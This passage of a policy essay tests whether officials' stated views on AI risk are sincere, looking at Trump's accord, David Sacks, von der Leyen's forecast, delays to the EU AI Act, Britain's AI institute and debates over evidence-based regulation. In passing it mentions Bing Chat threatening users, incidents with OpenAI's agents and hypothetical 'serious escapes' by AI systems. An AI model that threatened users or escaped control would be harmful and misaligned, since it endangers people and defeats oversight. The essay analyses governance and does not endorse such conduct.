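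- **29 September:** Trump met AI executives and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), the accord is voluntary and includes internal and external reviews of the companies' work.
- **4 October:** Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton said it would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

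Trump went from mocking guardrails to announcing outside reviews in fifteen days. He already knew about the July hack of Hugging Face when he mocked them, so the hack alone can't explain the change. But OpenAI also halted training of its most capable models in late September, after further incidents with its agents. An official who had thought the hack was a fluke could reasonably have changed his mind.

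Officials also had a political incentive to act. Voters were pressing lawmakers to curb or slow AI, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. An official might have asked for an accord because he took the incidents seriously or only because he wanted to look busy before the vote, so it is hard to infer his motive from the accord.

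It isn't clear that Trump's framing changed, though the amount of activity did. He called the accord "morally binding", but the companies agreed to police themselves, and he kept arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese firms and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misuse AI. Clayton has also rejected a pause. If the White House still insisted on the outside reviews a year after the election, when fewer voters were asking about them, that would be stronger evidence of a change of mind.

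The administration had already stopped an AI product when it saw a specific danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that a US export control order earlier in the year forced Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. The order makes it harder for officials to say that the dangers are too speculative to act on. It doesn't contradict Trump's later promises not to hold AI back, since a government can restrict foreigners' access to a model without wanting to slow research at home.

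Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that not being first "increases the identified and unidentified risks", particularly from adversaries. This argument should be checked for a double standard, because an unidentified risk could just as easily come from America's own most advanced model, and the leading country would encounter it first. Clayton thinks being first would make the risks easier to address. That may be true of risks from China, but he would need a separate argument for risks from the technology itself.

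Jay Clayton's interests are hard to assess. He used to chair the board of the investment firm Apollo, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and Apollo has put billions of dollars into financing AI and digital infrastructure, according to Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*. But the Securities and Exchange Commission brought 57 cases over digital assets while he ran it, so he has been willing to act against a young industry. A critic who suspects that Apollo shaped his views on AI would need to find what he said about AI before he joined the firm.

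Népszava also describes a change in Trump's position on cryptocurrencies that fits the incentive test better. In 2021 he wanted very strict regulation of them, but he became a supporter after his family's company had invested heavily in them. Anyone making the same charge about AI would have to show that what he stood to gain changed in a similar way, and when.

### David Sacks in and out of office

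Sacks was the White House's AI adviser when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. He stepped down earlier in 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. He has continued to raise the charge since leaving, which is some evidence that the job didn't dictate his view. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a 13 September post in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI that if their unreleased models were so frightening they should "go ahead" and slow down, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He called their request for rules a possible bid for regulatory capture.

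He has been consistent, but his incentives may have changed little, since he still advises Trump, for example. A proper test would compare dated records of the technology investments Gizmodo pointed to with his statements at the time. Without those records, his consistency is weak evidence that his view is independent of his interests.

Some of his proposals would cost AI companies money, which counts slightly in his favor. 凤凰网 reports that he agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that developers should be liable for unsafe products, and that he called transparency and audit standards a good idea if the auditors are truly independent. In his post he had said METR was too entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent. Listeners can check whether he is equally strict about the auditors that companies choose under Trump's accord.

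They can also ask how much liability Sacks wants. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that strict EU liability rules start on 9 December. If Sacks opposed similar rules in the United States, he would seem more likely to want neither liability nor an approval system than to prefer liability.

The post is weak on antitrust law. Sacks said the two companies didn't need an exemption, but he also said the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". Antitrust law might forbid such an agreement between the two leading competitors, which is why Amodei had asked for the exemption. Sacks may have meant that each company should decide separately, but then neither could be sure the other would hold back.

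Sacks also proposed his own test of the companies' motives: "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". A sincere company might fail it because it feared its rival would carry on. OpenAI paused some of its work within two weeks, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with Sacks. By his own test, the pause should have earned the company some goodwill. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic", and a listener could ask him whether the pause had changed his view.

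### The Commission president's forecast

On 20 May 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked for a more flexible EU budget (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She said that when officials negotiated the existing budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". In her next sentence she said it was "simply impossible" to know how far innovation would have gone by the end of the next budget period.

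She presented AI as predictable and then as unpredictable, in support of the same request. The two claims cover different periods, and a person can sensibly forecast one year ahead but not ten. Still, both suited the Commission, which would gain freedom to move money. She complained that 90% of the budget was allocated from the start. The failure of the old forecast was enough to support her case for flexibility, and the new forecast mostly made that case more dramatic.

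The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to find out where the forecast came from. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that, after a long delay, the Commission named statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang. More than 70 scientists then signed a letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim, and Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, later put the number above 200. The signatories called the executives' statements marketing, driven by profit and ideology.

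The files don't contradict von der Leyen's statement as they did Ross's. She said what the Commission expected, and the Commission had sources for that expectation. But all three sources ran companies that profit from excitement about AI, and she didn't tell her audience that. When an official repeats an interested party's forecast as her own, it sounds like an independent judgment.

But the critics went too far if they meant that executives' forecasts are worthless. In Todd's tally, company leaders came closest to predicting AI's recent progress. "Approach human reasoning" is also too vague to score, because whether she was right depends on how impressed someone is by the models of 2026. The signatories could have registered their own prediction for 2026.

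The Commission responded by retreating to a more modest claim. A spokesperson said that it wasn't predicting human-level AI next year, only observing that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The President could have said this in May. The retreat was reasonable, and it would become evidence of bad faith only if she later repeated the bolder claim without better sources.

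RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the campaign group also complained to the European Ombudsman that a Commission response to a request for documents contained a link generated by ChatGPT. The Commission replied that humans always oversee its use of AI. People who request the evidence behind a speech should also ask when officials collected it, because sources found after the speech can't have been the reason for it.

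### Delaying the AI Act

Von der Leyen's first Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in 2021. Raluca Csernatoni, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2025, described the EU's approach as strongly precautionary and ethics-driven. In 2023, during negotiations over the law, von der Leyen called for safeguards and for an international body to assess AI's "risks and benefits to humanity", according to Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. At the Paris summit in February 2025, she spoke of accelerating and "embracing a way of life where AI is everywhere", according to Teiss' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*.

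The first major amendment to the Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. When the Commission proposed the delay, it said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

The two sets of reasons are compatible, because a government can think both that a rule protects people's rights and that companies can't obey it without standards. The postponed duties mainly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while developers of the most capable general models have separate obligations, so the delay is weak evidence about the Commission's view of catastrophic risk.

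The Commission had another motive, competitiveness, but it stated this openly, so it was not a pretext. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, says that von der Leyen's second Commission put competitiveness at the core of its agenda, following reports by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta in 2024. To find out which reason explains the delay, a critic could ask whether the Commission would support starting the duties early if the standards were finished early. If it refused, the standards would look less like the reason.

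### Britain's institute and its missing bill

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Donald Trump's return to office the month before might explain the change, since his administration disliked talk of AI safety and Britain wanted good relations with it. A British election doesn't explain it, because the same party had been in power since the previous July.

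The new name differs from the old one only in emphasis, and it may be more accurate for catastrophic risk. Anyone who suspects a larger change could compare the institute's publications from the two years before the renaming with those from the two years after. If its work on loss of control continued, the government changed only the name.

The bill is a better test because the governing party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill, and a week later a parliamentary committee called for one. Ministers haven't strictly broken the promise, because it had no deadline. They may have honest reasons to wait, such as not wanting to write rules that new models would soon make obsolete. But a minister who gives that reason should say what would have to stabilise before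 legislation, since AI may never stop changing.

### Asking for more evidence

Governments that delay often say they want policy based on evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address. Their 2025 article in *Science* added that policy should itself help produce evidence faster. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued similarly in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

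Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that industries have used the same demand for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. They print three anonymous calls for more evidence and ask readers to guess which concern AI. The quotations come from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a letter opposing California's AI bill SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "usually the first reaction of the guilty".

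The quiz is clever but proves little about motives, because honest people who think the evidence is thin would use the same words, and sometimes they are right. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from quotes out of context. Their explanation of why the available evidence is lopsided is more convincing. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and unprecedented ones have no record. Before the *Challenger* disaster, nine successful launches had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

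Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen people behind the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies. They name a Meta vice president and several company founders. The website later added a note that some had unlisted affiliations, but gave no details. Readers should have been told about these ties, but they don't refute the article's argument.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence and AI improves in a sudden leap, it may be too late to protect anyone. The framing of AI risk partly determines which mistake looks worse. A government that trusts the trends can plan when to decide, but one that expects a black swan could still be waiting for evidence when a disaster happens.

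Casper and colleagues partly resolve the dilemma by separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, an ingredient ban is an example of the first and a nutrition label of the second. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a reporting duty, because the reports supply the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and registration of large models. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine in full and five in part, while Britain had only one, a national AI institute.

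Whether an official supports rules that produce evidence is a much better test of sincerity than the quiz, because someone who wants more evidence should usually support such rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of officials who sincerely want evidence would back mandatory incident reports, compared with 30% of those who want delay. A listener who was 50% confident in an official's sincerity would then become 73% confident if the official backed the reports, and 22% confident if the official opposed them. Newsom does well on this test. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

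Some honest officials would still say no. Casper and colleagues call the cost of extra paperwork "practically negligible" next to AI's risks, but that depends on the size of those risks, which the two sides dispute. A company may also fear that its reports will lead to lawsuits or stricter laws. Casper and colleagues accept that they could, but answer that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. They also point out that lawyers already advise companies not to write down dangers, because opponents could use the documents in court. A duty to document risks would therefore also help outsiders by creating the kind of internal record that exposed Exxon.

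### Triggers, review dates and later checks

An agency can make itself easier to test by publishing the conditions under which it would act. Like companies' if-then commitments, these work best if they can either tighten or loosen policy. A regulator might announce that it will require testing before release if developers report more than five serious escapes in a year, and that it will drop the reporting duty if they report none in three years. The second commitment matters because a regulator has a reason to keep finding danger if its staff and budget depend on it.

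Published triggers also survive a change of government better than speeches do. A new minister can abolish them, but she has to do it openly, and people can ask for her reasons. But an agency could choose a trigger it never expects to be met, so it should also publish how likely it thinks each one is to be met.

Review dates help only if the review can reach an unwelcome conclusion. Clayton's 120 days end on 1 February 2027, counting from the day of his appointment. Cybernews, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the task force was chartered to find ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". If it then recommends no new laws, this will be weak evidence that it considered them unnecessary, because it was asked for measures that need no new laws. Clayton could make the report more useful by stating which incidents would lead him to ask Congress for new powers.

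An agency can also record what it expects a rule to do and have someone outside the agency check the result. Suppose it predicts that a reporting duty will cost each developer $1 million a year and bring in 20 serious reports, but the actual figures are $3 million and four reports. An agency attached to its rule could say that so few reports prove the rule is deterring accidents, even though it was ready to say that many reports would prove the rule was needed. It can't use both explanations if it has to write down beforehand what a low number would mean.
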